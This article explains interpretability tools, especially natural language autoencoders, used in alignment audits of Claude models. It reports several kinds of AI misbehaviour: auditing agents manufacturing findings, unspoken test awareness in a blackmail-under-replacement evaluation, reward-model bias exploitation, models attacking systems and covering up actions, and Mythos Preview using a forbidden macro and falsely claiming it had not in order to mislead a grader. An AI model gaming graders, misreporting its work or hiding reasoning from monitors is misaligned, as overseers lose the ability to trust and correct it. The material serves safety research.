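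Audits can also report problems that don't exist. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditing agents to investigate models through conversation. With simple rewards for finding problems, the agents learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low. Neuron-based audits need the same control, because an auditor with hundreds of thousands of labelled neurons has even more material for a false story.

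### Describing an activation in words

Some of the most useful findings from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 concerned behaviour that nobody had planted. The auditors used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. Its bottleneck is a passage of English text instead of a β-VAE's short list of numbers, so an NLA has no single units to read.

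An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under audit. The researchers take a single activation, which is the whole list of numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer, and insert it into the activation verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the original list.

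Write $\mathbf h$ for the original activation, $\hat{\mathbf h}$ for the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf h}$ for the average activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\text{average of } \|\mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mathbf h-\bar{\mathbf h}\|^2}.$$

If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.8, and the reconstructions had an error of 0.24, the FVE would be 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

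The verbalizer produces nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both halves on passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, and the FVE rose to 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, notes that the descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

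The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two halves could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries hidden information. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

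### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

The best-confirmed finding concerned early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In four other conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also referred to the new language before the model used it.

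The model seemed to be treating the user as a non-native English speaker, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Removing those examples and retraining the model would have given stronger evidence, but the researchers had correctly predicted a specific kind of data before finding it.

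In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and used its own result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

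To check this account, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature affects a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the sum. The model's reply drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on this early answer. Single units of this kind had done badly in the auditing benchmark, but here they helped to test a hypothesis that came from the text.

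The researchers can also use a description to intervene on the model. They edit the description, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two results to the model's activations. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words throughout the description changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description captured, rather loosely, something that affected the output.

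### Unspoken awareness of tests

One case in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't mention it came from an Anthropic safety evaluation. The model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run it declined to do so, and its written reasoning contained no suggestion that the scenario might be artificial. But an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

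This makes the refusal weaker evidence of what Opus 4.6 would do if it believed the situation was real, though it doesn't show that the model would blackmail a real engineer.

To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model judge whether the description at each one indicated awareness of a test. They counted a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions did. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the possibility of a test. For comparison, they counted two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work at Anthropic, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

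These percentages are not estimates of how strongly the model suspected a test. If a fraction $q$ of the descriptions indicate awareness, and the tokens are independent, the chance of counting a transcript is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}.$$

This is about 5% when $q$ is one in a thousand and 39% when it is one in a hundred, so a few false descriptions can have a large effect. The baseline is also imprecise, because two in 50 is consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. An evaluation just above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

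The researchers therefore also tested whether the measure changed as expected. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. This is good evidence that the verbalizer can read that direction, but weaker evidence about what happens without a push. In the other test, which was closer to normal conditions, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the falls were within the noise.

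The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less of this awareness than appeared openly in the model's written reasoning. Only a few of the thousands of tokens the model wrote mentioned the test, so a sample of 50 could easily miss them. But sampling can't explain why even the descriptions of tokens right next to those mentions didn't refer to a test.

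### The hidden objective, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model organism from the auditing game. They used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted a run as successful if the agent established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models.

Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with unexpected chocolate, and found that the NLA's description of the model's activations mentioned known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. Both the NLA and the SAE that failed to help were trained on general text without the Oxford documents.

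There are several reasons for caution:

- The NLA started as a copy of the organism, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford documents. An auditor with the weights of a real model could do the same, so this is a legitimate advantage, but an SAE doesn't share it.
- The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.
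- NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. They mainly helped agents to connect a habit they had noticed with its cause.
- Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, did well without an NLA. Given the data from every stage, they tended to look in the wrong place, and then the NLA helped.

### False details and high costs

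NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real source on the same subject, but the text did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens, so they read the descriptions for recurring themes.

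These checks compare descriptions with the text, so they can't test statements about the model's suspicions or plans, which may be more or less accurate than statements about the text. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so longer training may not reduce it.

An auditor also has difficulty telling which part of an activation led to the verbalizer's statement, whereas with an SAE she can point to a feature and see when it is active. The verbalizer is itself a large language model that nobody fully understands, and it might infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. It might also be unable to describe some things, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

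Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the reinforcement learning alone. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation, at 500 tokens per description, means generating 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider much longer conversations impractical. NLAs are therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious conversation than to checking everything a model does.

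### From decomposing models to monitoring them

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. This work includes monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

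One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems, including Claude, have already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this, and they can't wait for a complete account of its components.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring a model for errors and identifying their causes require different evidence. The researchers looked for SAE features that predicted when two small Gemma models would answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They screened out the many features that tracked something incidental, such as which letter the right answer had. The remaining features still predicted errors, which is useful for a monitor. Changing one of them shifted the model's preferences more than changing a random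 feature did, but it rarely changed the answer, and the direction of the shift varied with the prompt's wording and the order of the options. An investigator who named one of these features as the cause of an error would usually have been wrong.

Anthropic's system cards show how much progress auditors have made on each task using internal evidence. According to Lindsey, the late-2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads only the written reasoning can therefore miss more, but the finding doesn't show what the model was working out in any particular case.

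The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes an attempt to answer that harder question. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. NLA descriptions presented the false line as a way to mislead the grader, a motive that appeared nowhere in the model's written output.

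Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler experiment with Opus 4.6. They asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When they edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers more often. This supports the idea that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken response to a reward. But the result was fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also used a different model and task, so the claim about why Mythos Preview put the false line in its code still depends on the descriptions.
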